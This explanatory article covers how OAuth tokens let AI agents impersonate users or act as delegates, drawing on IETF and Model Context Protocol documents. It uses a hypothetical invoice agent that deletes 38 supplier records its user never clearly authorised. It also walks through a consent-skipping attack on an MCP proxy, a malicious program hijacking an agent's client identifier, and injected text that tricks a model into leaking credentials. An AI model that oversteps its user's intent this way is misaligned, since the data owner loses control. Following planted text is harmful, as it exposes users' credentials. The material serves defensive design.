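# Impersonation and delegation when AI agents act with a user's authority

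## How an AI agent comes to hold a user's authority

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on other systems. It may read someone's mail, change records in a company database or write code to a repository. These systems accept requests only from callers they can recognise, so an agent that works for a person needs a credential, which it presents with each request as proof that the person allowed the work. The credential can identify only the user (impersonation) or both the user and the agent (delegation). Both arrangements usually build on OAuth, a family of standards designed for ordinary web applications years before language models could act on other systems.

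### What an agent does, and why it needs a credential

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, describes an agent as a program running a loop. The program passes a user's instruction to a language model, along with descriptions of the available tools, and the model returns output that selects a tool. The program calls that tool, feeds the result back to the model and repeats this until either the model or the program's own logic ends the task.

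The program and the model are separate, and only the program should hold the credential. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model any access to it, because an attacker could plant text in a document or web page that manipulates the model into disclosing the credential. This rule protects the credential from theft but does little to prevent a bad choice of action, since the program will attach the same valid credential to whatever call the model selects unless someone has added a further check.

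Bad choices are a concern because of how people instruct agents. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation (an industry body that maintains sign-in standards), contrasts agents with software that people operate through buttons and forms. A click on "Delete" is a clear, recordable statement of what the user wants. A typed request, a forwarded email thread or a photograph of an invoice is much less clear, and the agent has to work out from it both the task and its limits. The service at the other end usually receives only the agent's resulting call, but still has to decide whether this agent may take this action for this person at this time.

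The crudest way to give an agent a user's authority is to give it the user's password. Web applications did this for years. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems, using the example of a printing service that needs to fetch a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and could then do everything the user could do, with no time limit. The user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any one of them exposed the password and all the data it protected. These problems are more serious with an AI agent because it chooses its own next step.

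### The four roles

OAuth separates the application from the user and gives the application its own credential. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current text, was still a draft in September 2026. It combines the 2012 standard with later security fixes and drops features that proved unsafe. It defines four roles, which an office example can illustrate.

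Suppose Alice, a finance clerk, wants an invoice agent to tidy the supplier records in her company's ledger service.

- Alice is the user. OAuth's own term is "resource owner", which means a party able to grant access. She does not own the ledger, but she has access to it and can lend some of that access out.
- The invoice agent is the client, the application that requests a token and uses it.
- The authorization server is the system that checks who Alice is, obtains her approval and issues the token. In a company this is often the same system that handles staff sign-in.
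- The ledger is the resource server: it receives the token and decides whether to carry out the request.

Agents fit these roles fairly easily. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data, uses them directly. The tool's server acts as the resource server, and the program that connects to it is an OAuth client acting for a user. South says the protocol is more widely adopted than its rivals and notes that its initial design had no authentication, which its maintainers added after complaints and discussion.

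### One ordinary consent flow

An agent that has never dealt with the ledger starts by sending it a request, which the ledger refuses. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes this stage for a desktop assistant using the Model Context Protocol. The assistant sends a request with no token, and the service refuses it and returns a pointer to a document listing the authorization servers it trusts. The agent then knows where to send Alice. Hardt and colleagues describe the remaining steps as follows.

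1. The agent directs Alice's browser to the authorization server. The request carries the agent's identifier, the permissions it wants and the address to which the browser should return. It also carries a scrambled version (a cryptographic hash) of a secret that the agent has just generated and kept to itself.
2. Alice signs in at the authorization server, with her password and whatever else her employer requires. The server tells her which application is asking and for what. She approves.
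3. The server sends her browser back to the agent with an authorization code, a temporary voucher that should last ten minutes at most.
4. The agent contacts the authorization server directly and presents the code together with the original secret. If the agent has credentials of its own, it proves its identity at this point too. Somebody who intercepted the code on its way through the browser would not have the secret and could not redeem it.
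5. The authorization server returns an access token, a credential good for a limited time, and perhaps a refresh token.
6. The agent attaches the access token to each request it sends to the ledger, and the ledger checks the token before acting.

The agent never receives Alice's password. She has approved a scope, which is the list of permissions the token carries. An application that only needs to read can request a read-only scope, and its token then cannot be used to change anything. The authorization server may grant less than the agent requested, provided it tells the agent.

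OAuth lets the people who run the authorization server choose the permissions, and their choices limit how finely Alice can consent. If a single permission covers both correcting a supplier's address and deleting the supplier, she cannot allow the correction without also allowing the deletion.

### What the ledger receives

The access token may be a meaningless string that the ledger looks up, either in a database or by querying the authorization server. It may also contain the information itself, under a digital signature that shows nobody has altered it. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, standardised a format for signed tokens of this sort. The information sits in claims, which are named statements inside the token. A token for the invoice agent might include these five:

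```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "aud": "ledger-service",
  "scope": "suppliers.read suppliers.write",
  "exp": 1791212400
}
```

The subject, `sub`, is the party the token is about, here Alice. When an application acts for itself, with no user involved, `sub` holds the application's own identifier. `client_id` identifies the application that obtained the token, and `scope` lists what the token permits. The audience, `aud`, is the service meant to accept the token, so a token for the ledger does not work at the payroll system. `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 15:00 UTC on 5 October 2026. Bertocci also requires the issuer's identity, the time of issue and a unique identifier for the token.

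For agents, Kasselman and colleagues use the same two identity claims, with the agent in `client_id` and the user in `sub`, and expect the service to consider both. How much `client_id` proves depends on how the application got it. Some authorization servers let an application register itself automatically, without anyone establishing who wrote it or who runs it. Hardt and colleagues caution that when such a client authenticates, it shows only that it is the same client as last time.

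When the token arrives, the ledger checks that the right authorization server issued it, that the signature is valid, that the ledger is its intended audience and that it has not expired, allowing a few minutes for differences between clocks. The ledger then compares the scope with the request and applies any rules of its own. It returns an error if the token fails the basic checks or the request exceeds the scope.

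With a signed token, the ledger can do all this without contacting the authorization server. Hardt and colleagues count that as an advantage because the authorization server applies its policies once, when it creates the token, and the service then only has to validate the token. This saves a busy service a great deal of work, and it also means that a single policy decision can allow a thousand calls.

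### Bearer tokens, expiry and refresh

Unless the parties add a further safeguard, the access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. The ledger can verify that the token is genuine but cannot determine from the token alone which program sent it. If the agent's token leaks into a log file, anyone who finds it there can use it just as the agent could. Hardt and colleagues recommend binding tokens to a particular sender, which must then prove with each request that it holds a secret key.

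They also recommend short token lifetimes, so that a leaked token soon stops working. The example token in their draft lasts one hour. Tokens can last longer in practice. The example in Bertocci's standard has issue and expiry times about 245 days apart, though this was presumably not meant as a recommendation.

A big clean-up job may outlast the one-hour access token, so the agent uses a refresh token to get a new one. It sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the ledger. The server returns an access token with the same scope or a narrower one, and Alice need not be present. The authorization server determines how long this can continue. One policy that Hardt and colleagues mention extends the refresh token's life as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. Under that policy, an agent that ran daily might never have to ask Alice again, though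 the server can still cancel the refresh token early, for instance when she withdraws the application's access.

None of this is unique to agents. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group under the Linux Foundation that hosts standards for agents, points out that company systems have run background jobs on a user's behalf for many years. It expects such jobs to become more common as agents take on long-running tasks that span several systems.

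Dissanayaka sees a sharper break between agents and older applications. In an older application, the person who clicks "Approve" and the program that makes the call feel like one actor, because the call follows more or less directly from something the person just did. With an agent, the person consents once and the program may then make hundreds of calls, including some the person never pictured. The token is evidence that the person granted access, but not that they wanted any particular call. Background jobs already had a version of this gap, but someone had written out in advance what a nightly backup would do, and nobody has done that for an agent.

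### Ten minutes in the ledger

Alice tells the invoice agent to tidy the supplier records and goes back to her own work in the same ledger. Between 14:00 and 14:10, the agent makes 1,200 calls and Alice makes 6 by hand. One of the agent's calls deletes 38 supplier records.

That call could have passed every check described above. The token was genuine and had not expired, the ledger was its intended audience, and `suppliers.write` covered deletion. The ledger could not check whether Alice's instruction to tidy included deleting suppliers, because it never received that instruction.

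The ledger's owner may know even less if Alice gave the agent access without the consent flow. The consent flow is the orderly way to do it, but she could instead have let the agent use her own signed-in session or a key she already had. South reports that services today often cannot tell an agent's actions apart from the user's. In that case, all 1,206 calls, including the deletion, would look like Alice's own. Closing her account would stop the agent, but it would also keep Alice from doing her job as a finance clerk.

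With 38 suppliers missing and two more calls arriving every second, the owner has to find out who did this and how to stop it without stopping Alice.

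## What impersonation and delegation mean in a token

The ledger can separate the agent's 1,200 calls from Alice's 6 only if the agent's token identifies the agent, which it does under delegation but not under impersonation. Most engineers cite the definitions in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2020 as RFC 8693. Most of the document describes token exchange, in which a program gives the authorization server one token and receives another.

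Impersonation and delegation had to be defined because a token exchange often involves a go-between. Jones and colleagues start with a service, A, that has to call a second service, C, to complete a request from a user, B. C could receive a token that identifies only B, or one that identifies A as itself and records that A is acting for B. Jones and colleagues accept both and leave the choice to each site's policy and authorization system. In Alice's case, the invoice agent is A, Alice is B and the ledger is C.

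### The two definitions

Under impersonation, A has all of B's rights "within some defined rights context", and a service that receives the token in that context cannot distinguish A from B. For the invoice agent, the context might be the supplier records in the ledger. The agent would look like Alice there but would have no rights in the payroll system.

When B delegates to A, A keeps an identity separate from B's. B may have given A some of its rights, but everyone involved understands that A is acting as B's representative. Jones and colleagues write that "in a sense, A is an agent for B". They were writing before language models were used as agents, and meant "agent" in the ordinary sense of a representative.

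The definition of impersonation depends on what the receiving service can tell. Jones and colleagues allow that other parts of the identity system might be aware of the impersonation, though they do not require it. In one of their examples, a front-end service receives a user's token, proves its own identity to the authorization server with an identifier and a secret, and trades the user's token for one that works at a back-end service. The authorization server can therefore identify the front-end service. The new token, once decoded, gives the issuer, the audience, the times of issue and expiry, the user and a scope. It contains nothing about the front-end service, so the back end can identify only the user. If the invoice agent got its token this way, the authorization server could have a record of the exchange while the ledger had no sign that an agent existed.

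Impersonation can also be quite narrow. Jones and colleagues write that scope, time or a one-use restriction can limit it, and that the limit can sit in the token or outside it. The back-end token in their example lasts one minute. *Impersonation Approaches*, documentation from Curity, a company that sells sign-in software, overstates the difference between impersonation and delegation. It describes impersonation as more or less a complete takeover, whereas delegation lets a user choose to hand over only certain rights.

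Ping Identity, another sign-in vendor, uses an analogy to explain the difference between impersonation and delegation. A bank customer owes a friend $10 and cannot get to the bank. If she gives the friend a temporary PIN that allows one withdrawal of $10, then as far as the bank can tell, she withdrew the money herself. A cheque for $10 made out to the friend permits the same payment, but it also names the friend, who has to endorse it before the bank pays. The PIN corresponds to impersonation and the cheque to delegation.

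The invoice agent's token could likewise be limited to reading supplier records for five minutes and still be an impersonation token, if the ledger treated the agent as Alice. A delegation token could carry every permission Alice has. So knowing which kind of token a company uses tells you little about how much damage the agent can do.

Some calls involve neither impersonation nor delegation. Alice acts for herself when she corrects an address by hand, and the agent would act for itself if it used its own account to download its own settings. Jones and colleagues exclude a party acting on its own behalf from both definitions. So giving the agent its own account is not enough for delegation, because the service must also be able to identify whom the agent is working for.

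### Two exchanges for Alice's agent

Jones and colleagues work through one impersonation exchange and one delegation exchange in an appendix. In both, the client sends the authorization server a request that names the service where it wants to use the new token. The request must include a `subject_token`, which represents the party for whom the client is making the request. It may also include an `actor_token`, which represents the acting party, normally the one that will use the new token.

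The client in the impersonation example sends only a `subject_token`. Its subject is a user, bdc@example.net, and its scope covers orders, profile and history. This token is intended for the authorization server, so the client could not use it at the target service. The authorization server checks it and issues a bearer token, valid for an hour, with the same subject and scope. The new token's audience is the target service, and its issuer is the authorization server. It has no claim identifying the client, so the target service will treat whoever presents it as bdc@example.net.

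In the delegation example, the client sends a `subject_token` about user@example.net and an `actor_token` about admin@example.net. The user's token also contains a `may_act` claim, a statement that the administrator is allowed to act for the user. The authorization server issues a token whose subject is still the user, with an extra `act` claim that identifies the administrator as the actor. Jones and colleagues call this a composite token because it holds information about more than one party.

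Suppose now that Alice has signed in to the application where she types her instructions, and that the application has passed a token representing her to the invoice agent. The agent also has a token of its own. It can make either exchange:

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Sent as `subject_token` | Alice's token | Alice's token |
| Sent as `actor_token` | nothing | the agent's own token |
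| `iss` (issuer) in the new token | `login.example.com` | `login.example.com` |
| `sub` | `alice` | `alice` |
| `act` | absent | `{"sub": "invoice-agent"}` |
| `aud` | `ledger-service` | `ledger-service` |
| `scope` | `suppliers.read suppliers.write` | `suppliers.read suppliers.write` |
| `exp` | `1791212400` | `1791212400` |

The `act` claim is the only difference between the two new tokens. Both expire at 15:00, work only at the ledger and permit the call that deleted 38 suppliers. With the impersonation token, the ledger's software would have attributed that call to Alice, but with the composite token it could have attributed the call to the invoice agent working for Alice.

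Neither token in the appendix has a `client_id` claim. A token that names the agent in `client_id` but has no `act` claim, like the one Alice's agent received through the ordinary consent flow, falls somewhere between impersonation and delegation.

Sending an `actor_token` does not guarantee a composite token. Jones and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether and when to issue one, and in their delegation example the server's policy calls for it. An agent's developer could send both tokens to a differently configured server and get back a token that names only Alice. The developer might not notice, because clients generally have no need to look inside the tokens they receive.

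For both impersonation and delegation, the authorization server also has to decide which clients may exchange tokens. It can require a client to authenticate before any exchange. If it does not, Jones and colleagues explain, anyone who gets hold of a stolen token can trade it for further tokens. Authentication also lets the server check which programs may impersonate Alice and which may act for her under their own names.

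### What the ledger may take into account

The `act` claim contains only information that identifies the actor. Often `sub` is enough, but if two issuers might use the same name for different parties, the claim can also include the issuer. Jones and colleagues rule out an expiry time or an audience inside `act` because they would have no meaning there. The composite token has one expiry time and one scope, and it does not list Alice's permissions separately from the agent's.

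Jones and colleagues require the service to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims (those outside `act`) and the current actor. If work has passed through several programs, nested `act` claims record the earlier ones as history, which the service must not use in the decision. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2019), a late draft of the same standard, lists this rule among the changes in revision 14, so it was added fairly late.

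The ledger may base its decision on these facts from Alice's composite token: the subject is Alice, the scope includes `suppliers.write`, the token is current and intended for the ledger, and the actor is the invoice agent. The ledger's owner could then add a rule that no agent may delete suppliers, even for a user who is allowed to. With that rule, the ledger would have refused the agent's deletion but accepted the same request from Alice. The owner could not apply the rule to the impersonation token, because that token does not name an actor.

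The rule limits what the ledger may consider, but it doesn't seem to require the ledger to treat the agent differently from Alice. Older software written without agents in mind might read `sub`, find Alice and carry out the request. The company would then get the same result as impersonation, even though it had issued composite tokens.

Curity shows an alternative format that avoids this failure. It puts the party that signed in under `sub` and the party it is acting for in an added claim, `act_as`. In Alice's case, `sub` would be the invoice agent and `act_as` would be Alice. If the ledger ignored `act_as`, it would treat the request as the agent's own and grant only the agent's own rights, which ought to be few. Curity argues that this is more secure because the token represents the party that authenticated, but concedes that every receiving application needs code to process the extra claim.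 Jones and colleagues did not define `act_as` as a claim, so a company that chooses this format cannot expect other people's software to process it.

### Delegation without an actor token

Jones and colleagues say, when introducing the impersonation example, that delegation is impossible with a `subject_token` but no `actor_token`. This seems hard to reconcile with their example of nested `act` claims elsewhere in the document.

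In that example, service77 calls service16 with a user's token. Service16 then needs to call service26, so it exchanges that token for one that service26 will accept. The new token has the user as its subject, service16 as the current actor and service77 as a prior actor. Jones and colleagues explain that such a token might arise if the authorization server "notes the situation" when it issues the new token. They mention the token that service16 received and exchanged, but no `actor_token`, so the server appears to have recorded service16 as the actor without a request to do so.

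Service16 may have authenticated itself when it made the request, which would have let the server identify it. That is likelier than service16 sending an `actor_token` that the description leaves out. Jones and colleagues' explanation of `may_act` supports the authentication explanation. They write that the server can use the claim to check whether "the client (or party identified in the actor_token)" may engage in the delegation, which treats the client itself as a possible actor. Ping Identity's guide goes further and defines the actor as the entity that exchanges the token.

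An earlier draft of *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, December 2015) suggests where the remark came from. It describes the client in the impersonation example as anonymous, and the request in the published version still carries no credentials for the client. If the server cannot identify the client and has no `actor_token`, it cannot name an actor, so the remark is correct for that particular request.

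The December draft did not contain the remark, but it did have a parameter called `want_composite`, which a client could set to ask for a composite token. Jones records that the working group removed the parameter in revision 6. After that, the only standard way for a client to ask for delegation was to send an `actor_token`. The remark makes best sense as a statement about what a client can request, rather than as a ban on the server naming a client that it has authenticated.

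Alice's company can configure its authorization server to put the invoice agent in `act` even when the agent's developer sends only Alice's token, as long as the server authenticates the agent. The company does not have to wait for every developer to adopt the second parameter, but it cannot assume that other organizations' servers will also add the agent to `act`.

### How "on behalf of" came to cover both

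People often say that an agent acts "on behalf of" a user. The phrase sounds like delegation, and some engineers use it only in that sense, but others also use it for impersonation. This confusion is older than OAuth's token exchange.

It goes back to WS-Trust, an older protocol in which programs request tokens by sending XML messages. A program making a request for another party named that party in an element called `OnBehalfOf`. *Missing element for requesting a security token to actas a different identity*, which Goodner proposed to the protocol's committee in March 2008, gave the example of a client calling one server, which needed a second server to finish the job and had to prove to it that the request was for the client. The client could use an element called `DelegateTo` to request a suitable token and then hand it to the first server. But the protocol gave the first server no way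 to request a token itself that would let it act as the client.

Goodner's solution was a new element, `ActAs`. OASIS, the standards body responsible for the protocol, adopted his definition in *WS-Trust 1.4*. Under that definition, the token should contain information about the party named in the element, and the requesting program intends to use the token to act as that party. The definition does not require the token to contain information about the requesting program too. Goodner had made it optional for the first server to identify itself to the second. The specification therefore left open whether a service receiving an `ActAs` token would see only the named party or also the requesting program.

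Microsoft settled the meaning of `ActAs` and `OnBehalfOf` for developers who used its software. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* for Windows Identity Foundation, a toolkit for building sign-in into applications, explains that `ActAs` requests a token describing two parties, the requesting program and the party it acts for. The final recipient can see everyone involved and use that information for access control and auditing. `OnBehalfOf` requests a token describing only one party. Microsoft compares it to the impersonation feature in Windows and gives the example of a gateway that passes on a client's request for a token. The resulting token describes only the client, so the recipient cannot see that a gateway was involved. Micro Focus' *Identity Delegation and Impersonation* also matches `ActAs` with delegation and `OnBehalfOf` with impersonation.

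In this usage, `OnBehalfOf` meant impersonation and `ActAs` meant delegation. An English speaker would probably guess the reverse. Jones and Nadalin (2015), two of the people who brought the idea to OAuth, also wrote it the reverse way in the February 2015 draft of *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. They contrasted "on-behalf-of" with impersonation and wrote that when A acts on behalf of B, A keeps its own identity and is in a sense B's agent. Most of that passage remains in the published standard as the definition of delegation.

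The disagreement peaked on the working group's mailing list in July 2015. John Bradley, who worked on a rival draft, wrote that Jones and Nadalin had reversed the two terms compared with WS-Trust, citing Microsoft's documentation. Jones replied that he would be surprised if so, because the explanations came directly from WS-Trust. Nadalin, who co-wrote both documents, defended his reading by comparison with Kerberos, the system Windows uses for sign-in on company networks. He likened `ActAs` to a feature that lets a web server reach a database in the user's name, and `OnBehalfOf` to one that restricts which back-end services a front-end server can reach for the user.

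The two sides seem to have distinguished the terms by different properties. Microsoft's documentation distinguished them by how many parties the recipient can see. Nadalin's account of `OnBehalfOf` was mostly about where the go-between is allowed to go, and a token can restrict that whether or not it names the go-between. Bradley acknowledged that Nadalin, as an author, was about as authoritative as anyone could be, and said he did not much mind what the two things were called so long as developers were not confused. He had already suggested new terms, "impersonation" and "composite". Jones thought new terms would more likely add to the confusion. Brian Campbell, Bradley's co-author, recalled an earlier meeting on the draft at which several of them argued past one another for an hour.

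Later that month, Campbell and Bradley's rival draft, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2015), distinguished "delegation" from "impersonation", as the standard now does. It kept the old phrases as the names of request parameters. The `on_behalf_of` token identified the user. A client sent it alone to request impersonation and added an `act_as` token to request delegation.

By December the two camps had merged their work. Their joint draft renamed `on_behalf_of` as `subject_token` and `act_as` as `actor_token`, which gave the requests the form they have in the published appendix. The published standard requires a `subject_token` in every exchange and still uses the old phrase to define it, as representing the party "on behalf of whom the request is being made".

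"On behalf of" can reasonably describe both arrangements, because the phrase identifies the person the work is for, and that person is Alice whether or not the token identifies the agent. Curity writes that one party can act on behalf of another through either impersonation or delegation. Ping Identity uses the phrase more narrowly, describing delegation as the "on behalf of" relationship. A vendor that advertises an agent acting on Alice's behalf could therefore be issuing either of the tokens in the table, and the ledger's owner would have to look for an `act` claim to find out which.

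## Cases that fall between impersonation and delegation

An `act` claim is good evidence of delegation, but many tokens identify an agent without one, and a service can receive the claim and take no notice of it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that impersonation and delegation do not cover every situation, though the only exception they describe is a party acting for itself. There are others, because the contrast between the two terms combines four separate questions:

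1. Does the agent hold a credential of its own, separate from the ones Alice uses?
2. Does the token name the agent?
3. Did anyone authenticate the agent, or is the name merely a label?
4. Does the service read the name and record it?

If Alice gives the invoice agent her own session, the answer to all four questions is no, and the agent is plainly impersonating her. If the agent proves its identity, receives a composite token and calls a ledger that applies and logs the `act` claim, all four answers are yes. Many arrangements produce a mix of yes and no answers.

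### When a name is only a label

Decoding a token shows whether it names the agent, but not whether the name is true. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July 2026 revision, states that a client should identify itself on every request in a field called `clientInfo`. This field is outside the token and holds a name and version number that the program supplies itself, so it doesn't prove the client's identity either.

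The official announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) calls this information "client identity", but the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide for TypeScript developers, describes the field as self-reported. The guide considers it suitable for display, logging and debugging, and warns developers not to base security decisions on it. Any program could put `invoice-agent` there, so the label would be poor evidence of which program deleted 38 suppliers, though it would still help the ledger's owner sort ordinary traffic.

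Authentication requires proof, such as a secret or a signature made with a private key. The agent may give that proof to the authorization server, which then puts the agent's name in a signed token. The ledger can trust the name as far as it trusts the authorization server to have checked it.

### Credentials that name only Alice

When Alice signs in to the ledger's website, the site stores a session cookie in her browser so that she does not have to enter her password on every page. An agent with a copy of the cookie can make requests that look like hers. A personal access token, a key that a user generates in her account settings for scripts, has much the same effect. Under the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol, tool servers that run on the user's own machine should skip the protocol's authorization flow and take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings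 the computer passes to a program when it starts. Those credentials could include a personal access token that Alice has pasted into a configuration file.

Sharing the cookie or key is impersonation by any definition. But suppose Alice generates a separate key for the agent, named "invoice agent", and the ledger logs which key each call used. The agent now has its own credential, and the ledger's owner could separate its 1,200 calls from Alice's 6. The ledger would still treat every call as Alice's when deciding whether to allow it, so this remains impersonation for access decisions. But it is hard to call the agent indistinguishable from Alice in the log, even if its name there is only a label she typed.

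A browser agent working in Alice's logged-in session clicks the same buttons she does, and the browser attaches the same cookie, so the agent does not need to copy her credentials. This lets it use sites that give programs no other means of access. South writes that such agents effectively impersonate people, bypass the controls on programming interfaces and are nearly impossible to distinguish from the user.

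Under Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a browser agent would attach a cryptographic signature to each web request. The cookie would still identify only Alice, but the signature would show which agent platform sent the request. A service that checked the signature would know that it was not dealing with Alice directly, so the agent would no longer be impersonating her. This would still not be delegation, because the signature identifies the platform rather than Alice's particular agent and contains no evidence that she permitted anything. South presents Web Bot Auth as a way to establish basic trust on the public web and leaves permission for private resources to other methods.

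A different case is a new token that names only Alice, as in Jones and colleagues' impersonation example. The invoice agent exchanges Alice's token for this one, which gives it a credential of its own. Renewing Alice's token does not extend the agent's, and revoking hers generally does not revoke the agent's.

This is still impersonation, even if the agent authenticated itself to make the exchange, because the ledger receives only Alice's identity. An owner who wants to know who deleted the suppliers would have to ask whoever runs the authorization server.

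### The application's name in `client_id`

The token that Alice's agent obtained through the ordinary consent flow has `alice` in `sub` and `invoice-agent` in `client_id`. Some authorization servers put the application's identifier in `azp` ("authorized party") instead. Neither form of the token has an `act` claim, and engineers disagree about whether the token needs one.

South's October 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation doesn't require `act` for delegation. It describes true delegation as producing a token with two distinct identities, the user's in a claim such as `sub` and the agent's in a claim such as `act` or `azp`. Kasselman and colleagues similarly use `client_id` to identify the agent. On this view, Alice's agent was already using delegation.

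Jones and colleagues give the two claims different meanings. `act` indicates that delegation has occurred and identifies the party that received the authority, while `client_id` identifies the client that requested the token. But some of their wording supports South. They describe an access token as representing "a delegated authorization decision", whether or not it has an `act` claim. They also say that composite tokens are how delegation is "typically" expressed, which allows for other ways of expressing it. Their rule on access decisions allows the ledger to use any top-level claim, including `client_id`, so the ledger's owner could forbid deletions by `invoice-agent` even if the token has no `act` claim.

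McGuinness (2026) argues against inferring the actor from `client_id` or `azp`, which he calls "implicit delegation". His draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes stricter rules for naming actors. It distinguishes the registered application (`client_id`), the party whose authority is in use (`sub`) and the party using it (the `sub` inside `act`), and it states that `client_id` and `azp` are not actor identifiers. According to McGuinness, the inference fails when one registration serves several agents, when a request passes through intermediary services, or when a token crosses from one organization to another, because the registration then does not identify the program that is acting.

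A simpler problem arises even inside one company. Alice's 6 manual calls also go through an application, perhaps the ledger's own web page, and that application may have a `client_id` too. Her token would then contain `alice` and `ledger-web`, and the agent's would contain `alice` and `invoice-agent`. Because the two tokens have the same structure, the ledger can distinguish calls Alice made herself from calls a language model chose only if its owner keeps a list of which identifiers belong to agents.

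The list would not help if Alice used a single application with both ordinary buttons and a built-in agent, because requests from her clicks and from the agent would arrive under the same `client_id`. An `act` claim can distinguish them, provided the application gets a separate token for the agent's requests. McGuinness also recommends including a `sub_profile` claim inside `act` to classify the actor, for instance as `ai_agent`. This is useful because `act` can also name a human administrator, as it does in Jones and colleagues' example.

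South's reading is right for the invoice agent. The agent has its own registration, acts only on behalf of users, and is identifiable by name in the ledger. It isn't impersonating Alice, because its requests don't appear to come from her alone. But the reading doesn't extend to every token with a `client_id`. If it did, Alice would be delegating whenever she opened the ledger's web page.

Neither document settles the matter, because the white paper is not a technical standard and McGuinness's draft is one person's proposal, due to expire on 1 November 2026. Elsewhere in the white paper, South calls client identifiers uninformative, says they do not distinguish agents from traditional software, and considers them insufficient for a large, secure system of agents.

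### Shared and anonymous identifiers

Suppose the invoice agent's vendor distributes it as a desktop program, and every customer's copy uses the same `client_id`. The ledger can still distinguish Alice's agent from a colleague's because the tokens have different subjects, but it can't distinguish the copy on Alice's laptop from one she left running on an office computer. The `client_id` identifies only the product, so it is enough for applying a rule to that product but not for finding which copy caused a problem.

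A product that runs on customers' machines also has trouble proving its identity. Every customer receives the same program, so a secret built into it would not stay secret for long. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes the protocol's preferred method for clients and servers with no previous relationship. The developer publishes a description of the application at a web address, which becomes the `client_id`. The authorization server fetches the description and checks that the identifier inside matches that web address and that the developer has listed the address to which the client wants the browser returned.

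Whoever controls the web address therefore owns the identifier, but the program using it is not necessarily authenticated. The developer can publish a public key and have the client sign its requests, but this is optional. The protocol's example sets client authentication to "none" and lists return addresses on the user's machine. A malicious program on Alice's computer could present the invoice agent's web address as its `client_id`, wait for her to approve the familiar name, and collect the authorization code locally.

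The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that published descriptions cannot prevent this by themselves. It requires authorization servers to show the user the host name of the return address, and recommends that they add a warning if the client lists only local addresses. The genuine agent also triggers that warning, so the warning alone would not show Alice that something is wrong.

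Open registration, in which programs register themselves automatically, has nearly the opposite weakness. The identifier may well belong to a single copy of the program, but it isn't tied to anyone accountable, and South points out that this leaves no paper trail. The Model Context Protocol deprecated open registration in July 2026. Its policy allows at least twelve months before removal, and the method remains available for authorization servers that do not support published descriptions.

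An identifier with no known owner can still separate the agent's calls from Alice's. That rules out impersonation, so "delegation to an unidentified party" seems a fair description. The ledger shows that Alice gave her authority to a separate program, but the ledger's owner has no one to contact about the missing suppliers.

Sharing an identifier can also let one program benefit from the consent Alice gave to another. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a four-step attack on a proxy. The proxy is a tool server that connects many clients to an outside service and uses one fixed `client_id` with that service for all of them.

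1. Alice connects to the outside service through the proxy and approves it. The service's authorization server leaves a cookie in her browser that records her consent for the proxy's `client_id`.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, giving a return address that the attacker controls, and sends Alice a link.
3. She clicks it. The authorization server finds the cookie, assumes that she has already consented and skips the consent page.
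4. The proxy sends its own authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker trades the code for an access token and can then reach the outside service as Alice.

The outside service cannot distinguish the attacker's client from the one Alice meant to use, because requests from both arrive under the proxy's name. Each client registered separately with the proxy, so the proxy can tell them apart. The protocol therefore requires the proxy to get Alice's consent for each client before sending her on to the outside service.

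### Tool servers that forward a token

An agent often calls the ledger through a tool server. The easiest way to build such a server is to have it forward whatever token the agent sends, unchanged. The July 2026 text of the Model Context Protocol forbids this: the server "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client". The server may accept only tokens intended for it. To call the ledger, it needs a separate token from the ledger's authorization server.

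The Model Context Protocol gives several reasons why a tool server should not accept tokens issued for another service and forward them. The server may be unable to read these tokens, in which case it cannot tell its clients apart. The log of the service that receives the requests may attribute them to a source other than the tool server, which makes an investigation harder. A client may bypass rate limits or request checks that depend on the token's intended audience. If the tool server forwards tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token can extract data through the server, and if several services accept the same token, a break-in at one endangers the others. A server that begins as a simple relay may also need controls later, and these are easier to add if it has used separate tokens from the start.

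Forwarding can combine delegation and impersonation in one token. Suppose the invoice agent's composite token names Alice as subject and the agent as actor, and a tool server forwards it to a ledger that accepts it. The token correctly identifies the agent as acting for Alice, but it doesn't identify the tool server, which is impersonating the agent. So it makes little sense to call a token "an impersonation token" without specifying which party it might hide.

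If the tool server follows the rule, it could exchange the agent's token for a new one that names Alice as the subject, the tool server as the current actor and the invoice agent as an earlier actor. This gives the ledger a fuller record of who was involved, but earlier actors must not affect access decisions, so the ledger's owner could no longer refuse a deletion on the ground that the invoice agent had asked for it. The owner would have to restrict the tool server as a whole, or have the authorization server withhold the permission when it issues the new token.

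People who have to build these servers have objected to the ban on forwarding. The blogger peteski22 (2025) complained in *MCPs identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* that the June 2025 revision prohibited forwarding without providing a standard way for a tool server to authenticate to the service behind it. He wrote that even official implementations could not follow the advice. South found the same gap and said that developers often filled it with custom code.

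These complaints about the protocol are fair, but they do not address the reasons for the ban. South also describes a partial remedy, in which the tool server directs Alice to a web page outside the agent, where she can approve the server's access to the ledger. The tool server then gets its own token instead of using the agent's. That token would probably name only Alice and the tool server, so the ledger could have no record of the invoice agent even though everyone had followed the rules.

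### The agent's own account

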